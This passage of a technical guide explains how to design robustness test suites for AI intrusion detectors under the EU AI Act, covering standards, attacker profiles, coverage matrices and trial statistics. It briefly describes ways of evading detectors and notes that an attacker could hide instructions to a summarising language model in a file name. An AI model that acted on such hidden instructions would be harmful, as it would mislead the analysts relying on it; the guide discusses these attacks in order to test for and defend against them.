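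Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester must first decide what should remain stable ("robustness of what") and then which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). Both choices depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. For the perimeter detector, the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate might have to remain stable through fog, a dead camera and snow on the ground.

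They support this with two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Both studies compared the area under the ROC curve before and after a disturbance, but the tests had little else in common. The kidney cancer researchers subjected their system to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The comparison shows that similar products can face different tests, but not that both choices were right, since a hospital could reasonably want each system to pass both tests.

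Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. A general standard would set principles and vocabulary for all AI systems. Domain-specific standards would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and ways to mitigate them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could contribute new methods between official updates. The vendor of the perimeter detector would look up the standard for its domain, select the disturbances that apply, choose tests from the repository and justify limits that suit the intended sites.

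Under uniform thresholds, the vendor would instead run a prescribed test and either pass or fail. The standard might allow at most 5% of staged intruders to go undetected at 50 metres' visibility, with no more than one false alarm an hour. This would prevent vendors from choosing an easy target and certifying that they had met it. Buyers could compare products directly, and a market surveillance authority could repeat the test on a unit it had bought. Small vendors would not have to pay for an analysis to justify their own limits.

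But a single figure would suit few sites well. Missing 5% of intruders may be tolerable at a site with a second fence and a guard nearby, but unacceptable where the patrol needs twenty minutes to arrive. Vendors would also have a reason to tune their products to fog at 50 metres and neglect fog at 30.

The Commission's documents do not settle the matter. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of horizontal requirements, which apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. The centre also expects the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They find more support in the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies, which allows specifications for particular domains and calls for at least a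 range of technical options.

A horizontal requirement need not set a uniform threshold, however, because a standard could specify the test method and leave the limits open. For perimeter detectors, it could define the grades of fog, the staged intrusions and the two error rates to report, while each vendor set limits according to the risk at the intended sites. Results would then be comparable even where the limits differed. This seems better than a single pass mark or complete freedom, though someone would still have to challenge limits that are too lenient. The layered proposal has the same weakness, since vendors could fill the repository with undemanding methods unless the standards bodies screened them carefully.

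### Where the harmonised standards stand

CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee drafts a standard and submits it for public enquiry, and national members normally hold a formal vote before publication. The Commission then assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes clear that the standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited.

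| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry ended on 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry ended on 30 July, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision accuracy | Enquiry over, comments under review in July |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August |
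| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August |

Only the quality management standard gives a presumption of conformity so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its citation in October by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a vendor could follow it completely and still sell a detector that fails in fog.

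The dates for the enquiries come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Of the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the most relevant to the testing duties in Article 9. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes a cybersecurity draft that follows the list of attacks in Article 15(5) and offers objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. It covers organisational as well as technical solutions, which would help because that paragraph omits organisational ones. The January 2027 date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* is only planned.

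Work on robustness has made the least progress. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, Part 5 on robustness has a start date but no draft. The accuracy part has the same start date. Older documents place robustness in Part 2, because JTC 21 originally planned to cover it there with accuracy. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, now lists Part 2 as transparency. DIN still has a Part 2 entry with the old title above a summary about transparency, so anyone ordering the draft by its title could receive the wrong document.

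A robustness standard is unlikely to be ready when the duties begin on 2 December 2027. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected the enquiry on the quality management draft to open within weeks (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), and the Official Journal cited the finished standard about a year later. To meet the December 2027 date at that pace, the robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026, within five months of the project's start.

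CEN and CENELEC could save time through an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then address the enquiry comments only in the next version, so a standard could take effect with weaknesses that experts had already pointed out. This would be a particular concern for security testing. The Commission has added its own check before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A Council of the EU timeline shows that the Commission had already extended the deadline to August 2026, the month the separate robustness project began.

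If suitable standards are not available, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 15, but these do not give that presumption.

The drafting can be hard for outsiders to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that the public could not see the committee's minutes or its experts' affiliations, and that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied that it reviews finished standards and sends officials to meetings as non-voting observers. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

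On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures, and publicised this request two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a future standard contains a lenient limit for fog, a detector buyer should be able to find out whether vendors proposed it.

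### Guidance available in the meantime

Several documents can already help a provider design tests, but none gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15. A provider that follows them must still show that its methods and limits satisfy the Act.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European technical report, but this does not amount to a citation in the Official Journal. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the series as generic, and as too narrow because it leaves out other kinds of model.

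Part 2, as Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes it, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove that a property holds. For an image *x* of an intruder, a tester might try to prove that

score(*x′*) ≥ *t* for every image *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

In words, no change to the image smaller than *ε* can push the score below the alarm threshold *t*. A proof of this covers every change that small, including ones no tester would think of. But dense fog alters almost every pixel by a large amount, so the proof would not apply to it. The statistical methods in Part 3, which ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* lists as a draft, are closer to what a stress-testing suite does because they estimate performance from many sampled conditions.

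The telecommunications standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It covers threats such as data poisoning and includes security testing before release. It can help a vendor decide which protections to build and check, but it does not set a maximum miss rate for a detector under attack.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written practical guides to the Act's requirements. Its *Robustness guideline* is not binding, and AESIA presents it as an aid until the harmonised standards arrive, but it indicates what one national authority may expect to see. AESIA planned to revise the guideline after the 2026 amendments, so readers should check which edition they have. A version that still refers to "Part 2: Accuracy and Robustness" uses the standards committee's old numbering.

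## Choosing what the suite must cover

No standard yet lists the conditions that a security detector must withstand, so a provider has to derive them from the detector's intended purpose. The provider first describes the system, the conditions it should work in, how it can fail and who is likely to attack it. The provider then makes a matrix of conditions and intrusion types, chooses which cells to test, and records why it left out the rest.

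Each entry on the finished test list should be a claim that a test could refute. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that such a claim needs an object, a condition, and a required behaviour with an acceptance criterion. For example, a test could refute "The complete perimeter detector alerts the guard within ten seconds to at least 95% of people who walk through the fence line in fog with 50 metres' visibility", whereas "The detector is robust to bad weather" is too vague to test.

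### The system under test

The perimeter detector's model is only one part of the system under test, which also includes the cameras and radar, the preprocessing software that matches each radar track to the right patch of video, the alarm threshold, the queue that orders alarms, and the guard who reads them. If something breaks, a fallback takes over, such as the guard watching the live video.

Any of these parts can fail while the model works correctly. Mud can cover a lens, or a camera's clock can run two seconds slow, so the software matches a running intruder to an empty patch of grass. Someone may raise the threshold during a storm and forget to lower it, or a real alarm may be queued behind forty false ones. The fallback may also fail if nobody has tried it since installation.

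Testing the model without its pipeline is a common mistake because it takes only a folder of images and a script. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways to verify technical robustness, including stress tests, deliberate fault injection, simulated attacks and a check that a human can take over. Only one of these, checking whether confidence scores match actual performance, targets the model alone. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which predates the final Act, also applies the cybersecurity requirement to the whole system.

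Model-only tests are still useful because a tester can run thousands overnight and they help locate the cause when the whole system fails. But a sample of the same cases should go through the complete system, particularly cases that support a claim in the technical documentation.

The boundary should include outside services that the detector needs. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement about external components and supply chains only after surveying 128 practitioners, because their literature review had not produced one. The network detector, for example, depends on a switch that copies traffic to it. The vendor does not control that switch but can test what happens when the copying stops. If the analyst's screen only stops showing alerts, the analyst cannot tell a failed feed from a night without attacks.

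### Operating conditions

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every driving situation, but that test cases must still cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

A detector's domain needs measurable limits. The perimeter vendor might specify visibility of at least 50 metres, temperatures from −25 to 40 °C, wind up to 80 km/h and no more than 30 centimetres of snow on the ground. For the network detector, the limits might be 10 gigabits of traffic per second, 4,000 machines and a list of supported protocols.

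The suite should test normal conditions, the limits of the vendor's stated domain and a few points beyond them, because an intruder may come when conditions are outside those limits. Performance may collapse at 30 metres' visibility, which is outside the stated domain, but the guard still needs a warning that the detector can no longer monitor the fence.

Vendors can also make a test easier by narrowing the domain. If a substation has forty foggy nights a year, a detector meant only for clear weather leaves it unprotected on those nights. A buyer can spot this gap before buying by comparing the detector's stated limits with local weather records.

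### Failures and their costs

A detector can fail in other ways besides misses and false alarms. An alarm can come late, send the patrol to the wrong side of the site, or fail to reach the control room because the link is down. The whole detector can also stop working without anyone being notified.

The harm from an outage depends on what happens next. Suppose the radar restarts and detects nothing for 90 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 125 metres in that time, enough to cross the fence and reach a transformer. The network detector could be down for the same 90 seconds with little harm if it stores the traffic and analyses it afterwards. If it discards the traffic, it may lose the only trace of an intruder's first connection.

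The failure list should also include "more alarms than the guard can review", separately from individual false alarms.

### Describing the attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt the system, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract information from it. The six capabilities concern control of the training data, the labels, the model, its source code and its inputs, and the ability to query it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

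For the two running examples, the descriptions might look like this:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge of the detector | Number of tries | Access to training data or updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper thief | Steal cable before the patrol arrives | Whatever is visible from the road | A few nights | None |
| Saboteur | Reach a transformer unnoticed | Owns a unit of the same model | Unlimited on that unit, one at the site | None |
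| Ransomware group | Spread through the network without an alarm | Has a licensed copy of the product | Thousands on the copy, few at the company | None |
| Dishonest labelling contractor | Make the detector ignore one pattern of traffic | Knows some of the training data | One per retraining | Can change labels |

The number of tries matters because an attacker can learn from each one. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a model, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Some of these methods need only the model's final decision. Anyone outside the fence can see the perimeter detector's decision because the floodlights come on with each alarm. A thief is unlikely to approach the fence hundreds of times, but a saboteur with a second-hand unit can test ways to evade it in private.

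Real attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images rather than mathematical optimisation. That sample excludes any page the detector confidently accepted, so it could have missed the most skilful attacks. Even so, a suite that includes an optimised pattern on a coat but not a cheap foil blanket is poorly prioritised.

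### What the attack catalogues provide and omit

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer systems, can supply many of the network detector's attack types. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for ordinary company networks and 78 for industrial control systems in the October 2026 release. The release also adds campaigns against US water utilities, which may be useful models for an electricity company's own scenarios.

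MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends selecting from the many techniques by first drawing a diagram of how data flows through the system. The team then marks the components whose failure would defeat the system's purpose, considers what could go wrong with them, and looks for matching ATT&CK techniques. The network detector's vendor can drop techniques that leave no trace in network traffic, provided the instructions state this limit.

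In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". A suite needs to cover both, because hiding from a detector exploits different weaknesses than disabling it.

The number of techniques a suite covers is a poor measure of its quality. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules in three commercial products that detect attacks on individual computers. In late 2022, each product had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques, but only 25% to 26% when the researchers excluded rules for low and medium risks. All three products lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. Some of those happen outside the customer's computers, and detecting others would cause too many false alarms.

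One technique can also take many forms. An attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, the Registry or a command-line program, and each route leaves different evidence. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting these routes, so a product that detects two of eight known routes gets 2/8 instead of a green box. A test suite's coverage can be counted the same way.

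MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems themselves. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it now has monthly releases and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. Many of its recent additions concern language models and AI agents. These additions are relevant to the network detector if a language model summarises its alarms, since an attacker might hide instructions to the model in a file name. They add little for the perimeter detector.

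The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that occur without an attacker and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. It therefore does not cover fog or a thief who cuts a camera's power cable. The perimeter vendor will learn more about such cases from incident logs, maintenance records and the guards.

### The coverage matrices

A coverage matrix has a row for each stress condition and a column for each type of attack or intrusion. In the matrices below, the first letter in each cell gives the severity of a failure and the second gives the likelihood of the combination, rated high (H), medium (M) or low (L). The ratings are illustrative. A dash marks a combination that the provider has excluded.

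For the perimeter detector:

| Stress condition | Person walking | Person crawling | Vehicle | Harmless but unusual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clear night) | H/H | H/M | M/M | L/H |
| Dense fog | H/M | H/M | M/L | L/M |
| Storm with flying debris | H/L | H/L | M/L | H/H |
| Dead thermal camera | H/M | H/M | M/L | M/M |
| Lost link to control room | H/L | H/L | M/L | L/L |
| Heat-hiding blanket | H/M | H/M | – | L/L |

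Vehicles get a lower severity rating because a barrier inside this site's gate would delay them. Harmless activity gets the highest rating in a storm, when dozens of false alarms could lead the guard to mute the system.

For the network detector:

| Stress condition | Malware contacting its server | Intruder using a stolen password | Bulk data theft | Harmless but unusual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
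| None (normal load) | M/H | H/M | H/M | L/H |
| Overload with lost packets | M/M | H/M | H/M | M/M |
| No traffic copy from one segment | M/L | H/L | H/L | L/L |
| New malware family | M/H | – | H/M | – |
| Attacker imitates backups | M/L | H/M | H/H | – |
| Company-wide software rollout | M/M | H/M | H/L | M/H |

Likelihood is hard to rate because attackers choose their conditions. Suppose one intruder in ten crawls, and fog covers 2% of night hours. If the two were unrelated, 0.2% of intrusions would involve someone crawling in fog. If half of those who crawl also wait for fog, the figure is 5%. A vendor that relied on weather records alone would underestimate that figure by a factor of 25.

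A provider can measure how much of a matrix its suite covers. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing simulated driving, combines two figures:

- single-dimension coverage = categories tested ÷ categories that could occur
- pairwise coverage = pairs of categories tested ÷ pairs that could occur

Six tests of the perimeter detector, one from each row, could cover every condition and every type of activity. Single-dimension coverage would then be 100%, but pairwise coverage would be 6 out of 23 cells, or 26%. Neither figure reflects severity, so the provider should also list any H/H and H/M cells it has not tested.

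### Harmless but unusual activity

Test suites often include ordinary background activity and a range of attacks, but few harmless but unusual events. For example, a technician might arrive at three in the morning to replace a fuse and forget to tell the control room, or an administrator might copy the entire customer database to a new server. Such events are rare in ordinary data, and they are the ones a detector is most likely to mistake for attacks.

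Some attacks look identical to legitimate work. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls a technique ambiguous if the usual data does not show whether the person using it means harm. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects*, this is a particular problem when intruders use tools already on the victim's machines.

The suite should test these cases in pairs. In one case, the administrator copies the database, and in the other, an intruder with the administrator's password does exactly the same. If the detector receives identical data in both cases, no threshold can tell them apart. The vendor then has to add information, such as a list of planned maintenance, or declare the limitation.

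### Choosing combinations

Conditions can also combine. Suppose the perimeter vendor identifies eight conditions, each either absent or present at one of three strengths. That makes 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. At ten minutes per staged intrusion, testing every combination once would take about 15 months of nonstop testing for a single type of intrusion.

The vendor can start by testing each condition alone at every strength, which takes 24 tests plus a clear-weather baseline. Testing every pair at every strength would take another 252 tests, so the vendor may have to choose which pairs to test. Good candidates are pairs that weaken the same part of the system (such as fog and a dead thermal camera), pairs with a common cause (such as a storm and a lost link), and pairs that an attacker could arrange.

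NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* supports starting with small combinations. In NIST's studies, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A covering array reduces the number of tests because each test covers several pairs. For example, fog, a dead camera and a blanket can each be present or absent. Testing each condition alone and then all three together covers every pair of values in four tests. Testing the baseline, where all three are absent, and the three possible pairs of conditions also covers every pair of values in four tests, but never puts all three conditions together. The first set is the better choice here, with the baseline as a fifth test.

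NIST's rule comes mainly from conventional software, where a combination normally triggers a bug every time or not at all. A learned detector might miss one person crawling through fog and catch the next, so running each combination once is not enough.

Testing only selected combinations of changes can also miss many failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked AI models questions about images and altered the image, the wording or both. Each question had 40 versions with a single change and 400 with two. Two Qwen models failed at least one two-change test on 26% to 29% of the questions for which they had passed every single-change test. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual two-change tests failed, so an average would have looked excellent. An attacker who can rehearse against a security detector might find one such rare failure and use it repeatedly.

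Testing only the strongest changes still missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 11% to 14% failed in another combination. This may be partly because the researchers generated the changes separately at each strength, so a stronger version did not always contain the weaker one. Perimeter detectors could have a similar problem if the software switches from cameras to radar in dense fog but keeps using poor video in thin fog. The vendor should therefore test some pairs at moderate strength too.

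Past failures can help a vendor choose which combinations to test. With 25 additional tests per question, Wan and Wang found about 80% of the vulnerable questions when they first ran the combinations that had made other models fail. They found 65% to 68% when they started with the strongest changes, and 53% to 57% with pairwise covering arrays. These percentages may not carry over to detectors, but a vendor with records of failures in earlier versions should use those records.

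A tester can decide which larger combinations to run by checking whether conditions interact. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) compares the result for each pair with the result expected if the conditions acted independently. If the perimeter detector catches 90% of intruders in light fog and 80% with a dead camera, the expected rate with both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A measured rate of 50% would suggest that the two conditions make each other worse, and that the vendor should test them together with a third.

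Arif and colleagues also train a model to predict the results of three- and four-way combinations from tests of one or two conditions. Across five image and language tasks, its error in estimating aggregate robustness was below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. But the aggregate estimate can be accurate even when the tested model fails disastrously on one combination. Vendors can use these predictions to choose which combinations to test, but they still have to run the tests.

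Finally, the suite should include the most harmful combination of conditions that could occur naturally or that a described attacker could arrange or wait for. For the perimeter detector, that might be a saboteur crawling under a heat-hiding blanket in dense fog after the thermal camera has failed. Adding an 80 km/h wind would not make the test more useful, because wind that strong would disperse the fog.

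### Recording exclusions

For each omitted cell or combination, the provider should record the reason, the evidence for it, who approved it and what would change the decision. The perimeter vendor's record might include these entries:

| Exclusion | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle under a heat-hiding blanket | Impractical for any attacker described | An incident report describes one |
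| Drones | Outside the intended purpose, and the instructions exclude them | Sales material mentions drones |
| Dense fog with wind above 60 km/h | Absent from ten years of site weather records | The vendor sells to a site where both occur |
| Intrusion during a live high-voltage fault | Too dangerous to stage, so a simulation covers the loss of power and video | A safe test site becomes available |

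A vendor should not exclude a condition just because there is no convenient tool for testing it. Free software can add blur, noise and artificial fog to thousands of photographs in minutes, so a suite can easily end up with many of those tests and none for a frozen radar or a spider's web across the lens. If the vendor cannot yet test an important condition, it should record the gap, set a date for closing it, and warn customers in the meantime.

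The vendor should date and approve the exclusions before the first test run, as it does with its pass marks. If it later drops a condition because the detector failed under it, the vendor should keep the failed result in the record next to the new exclusion.

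## Setting pass marks and the number of trials

After choosing the test conditions, the vendor has to decide how many misses and false alarms to accept under each one. It also has to run enough trials to show that a good result was not luck.

### Starting from harm and workload

The limit on misses can start from the number of undetected attacks the site can tolerate. Suppose the power company expects four intrusions a year at the substation. Given the danger to the intruder and the cost of a lost transformer, it decides to accept one undetected intrusion every five years, or 0.2 a year:

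maximum miss rate = tolerable undetected intrusions ÷ expected intrusions = 0.2 ÷ 4 = 5%

An alarm that comes too late for the patrol should count as a miss here. The expected number of intrusions is often a guess. If the true figure is eight a year, the limit falls to 2.5%.

The limit on false alarms depends on how many alarms analysts can check. Four analysts who each spend six hours a day on alarms, at five minutes per alarm, can check 288 a day. If the detector raises more than that, some alarms go unread and have no effect.

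Tightening one limit makes the other harder to meet, so it helps to compare costs. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the cost of operating a detector and the damage from the attacks it misses. In the earlier example with a million connections a day, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches five more attacks but adds 180 false alarms, or 36 per extra attack caught. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches two more attacks but adds 1,800 false alarms, or 900 per extra attack caught. Of the three thresholds, 0.7 is therefore the cheapest if a missed attack costs between 36 and 900 times as much as a false alarm. This assumes that every extra alarm costs the same, which stops being true once the analysts run out of time.

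### Why rare attacks require a very low false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. But suppose the network detector scores 10 million flows a day (a flow is a record of one exchange between two machines), and 100 of them are malicious. If it catches 95% of the malicious flows, it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

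The four analysts can check 288 of these alarms a day. If they check them in no particular order, they will find about three attacks, so the company in effect misses 97% of attacks even though the detector misses only 5%. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise that share to almost half, and the analysts could check every alarm.

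Axelsson (1999) made the original version of this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging how likely an alarm is to be real. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

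In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered how many false alarms a person will put up with. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate means in practice.

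The share of alarms that are real depends on the mix of test cases, so vendors should be careful with it. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless flows, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and about one false one, so 99.9% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate also depends on what the tester counts. Counting packets instead of flows lowers the rate without removing any alarms. A pass mark in false alarms per day, at a stated volume of traffic, avoids both problems.

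### Absolute limits, drops and comparisons

Limits derived from harm and workload are absolute. They apply to the error rate itself, regardless of the detector's best performance. For alarms around nuclear sites, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a design goal of at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. Nuisance alarms have a harmless cause, such as moving grass. A fence with eight zones could therefore produce 16 alarms a day and still meet the goal. After the first year, the site uses its own data to set its rates, which is realistic but could give a site with frequent alarms a lenient limit. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls this guide technically out of date, so the 1997 figures are better as an example than as a target.

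A vendor can instead set a limit on the drop from normal performance. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the statistical methods in ISO/IEC 24029-1 define robustness this way. Such a limit helps show which conditions harm the detector but, as noted earlier, it can favour a poor detector. The vendor must also say how it measures the drop. A rise in the miss rate from 1% to 4% stays within a limit of five percentage points but breaks a rule that misses may at most double. A rise from 20% to 30% exceeds the five-point limit but satisfies the doubling rule.

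When a detector replaces an older system, the buyer will also want to know whether it is better. The 1997 NRC guide has a rough precedent, since it lets sites revise their alarm commitments under a procedure for changes that do not make the security plan less effective. The fairest test is to run both systems on the same intrusions. Suppose the old system misses seven of 60 staged intrusions and the new one misses two, including one that both miss. The systems then differ on only seven intrusions, and the new one does better on six of them. If the systems were equally good, the new one would do better on at least six of the seven about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks.

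Absolute limits on both error rates make the most sense as the pass mark, with "no worse than the old system" as a further condition where an old system exists. Matching the old system is weak evidence if that system was bad, and the old system may have no record in conditions such as dense fog.

### The number of trials

A trial is one staged attack, which the detector either catches or misses. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of at most *k* misses in *n* trials is

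P(at most *k* misses) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the vendor needs a result that a detector with a 5% miss rate would achieve at most 5% of the time. Such a detector has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials with no misses. Setting 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the vendor needs at least 59 trials. The same 5% limit gives the numbers below for tests that allow some misses.

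| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a detector with a true 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

The shortest test protects the buyer as well as the longer ones do, but the last column shows that it fails most detectors that are comfortably within the limit. A vendor that expects a miss rate of 2% should pay for a longer test.

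Stricter limits require many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are needed for a failure rate of 1%, and the same formula gives 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur also shows that a small clean test reveals little about rare failures. A system that fails 0.1% of the time is 77% as likely to pass 520 trials without a failure as one that fails half as often. A few hundred trials are therefore not enough for a vendor to promise a miss rate of 0.1%.

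The usual margin-of-error formula does not work here because, after 59 trials without a miss, it gives a miss rate of 0%, plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Fixing the limit and the stopping rule

Article 9 requires the provider to define its thresholds before testing. This also matters statistically, because the risk of passing a bad detector stays at 5% only if the vendor chose the pass mark and the number of trials without seeing the results. A vendor that keeps adding trials until the results look good gives a bad detector several chances to pass.

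This can happen even with a written procedure. The NRC's draft *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) sets a target of 90% detection with 95% confidence in each segment of fence. The segment passes if the system detects all 30 staged intrusions. If it does not, and a check finds nothing wrong with the equipment, the tester can stage ten more and pass the segment with 39 detections out of 40. The draft's table also accepts 48 out of 50.

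Only the first of these results reaches 95% confidence. Taken alone, 39 out of 40 gives about 92% and 48 out of 50 about 89%. If a tester works through all three stages, a system that detects exactly 90% of intruders has about a 14% chance of passing at one of them, nearly three times the intended 5% risk. If the number of trials were fixed in advance, the test would need 46 trials to allow one miss and 61 to allow two.

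The rest of the draft's procedure is worth copying. Testers choose the weakest spot in each segment, use the hardest-to-detect approach more often than the others, and test the segments in random order. The random order matters because testers who always tested one segment in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake an effect of the time of day for a difference between the segments.

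### False alarms per hour

For continuous sensors, the vendor needs hours of normal operation instead of trials. If false alarms arrive independently at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that there is fewer than one per 1,000 hours:

*T* ≥ ln 20 ÷ (1/1,000) ≈ 3,000 alarm-free hours

That is 125 days. If one false alarm occurs, the required time rises to about 4,750 hours. Showing a rate below one a day takes only three alarm-free days.

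Ten units could collect 3,000 hours in under two weeks, but the result would cover only that period's weather. False alarms tend to come in bursts, for example during storms, which breaks the assumption of a constant rate. The vendor should therefore set a separate limit for storms and spread the remaining hours over several sites and seasons.

### Variants of one attack

The 59 trials must also be independent, and in large test suites they often aren't. A vendor can generate hundreds of malware samples by making small changes to a few originals. If the detector catches one variant, it will probably catch others made from the same original, so each new variant adds less information than a new attack would.

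Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For families of *m* variants and a correlation *ρ* between results within a family, 600 variants from 30 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth

effective trials = 600 ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] = 600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 57

So even if the detector catches all 600, the vendor falls just short of the 59 trials it needs.

Adding more variants to each family barely helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on comparing AI models by human preference, uses the same relationship to show that correlated observations reach a ceiling. With a correlation of 0.5, no family can count for more than two independent trials. To reach 59 effective trials, the vendor would need 59 variants of each of its 30 families, or 1,770 samples. It could reach the same number by adding one more family of 20 variants, or by starting again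 with 45 families of two variants each, which takes only 90 samples.

The perimeter detector's trials have the same problem, though less obviously, if one employee crawls through the same patch of fog 59 times in a night. Spreading the trials over several nights, people and stretches of fence costs more but provides far better evidence.

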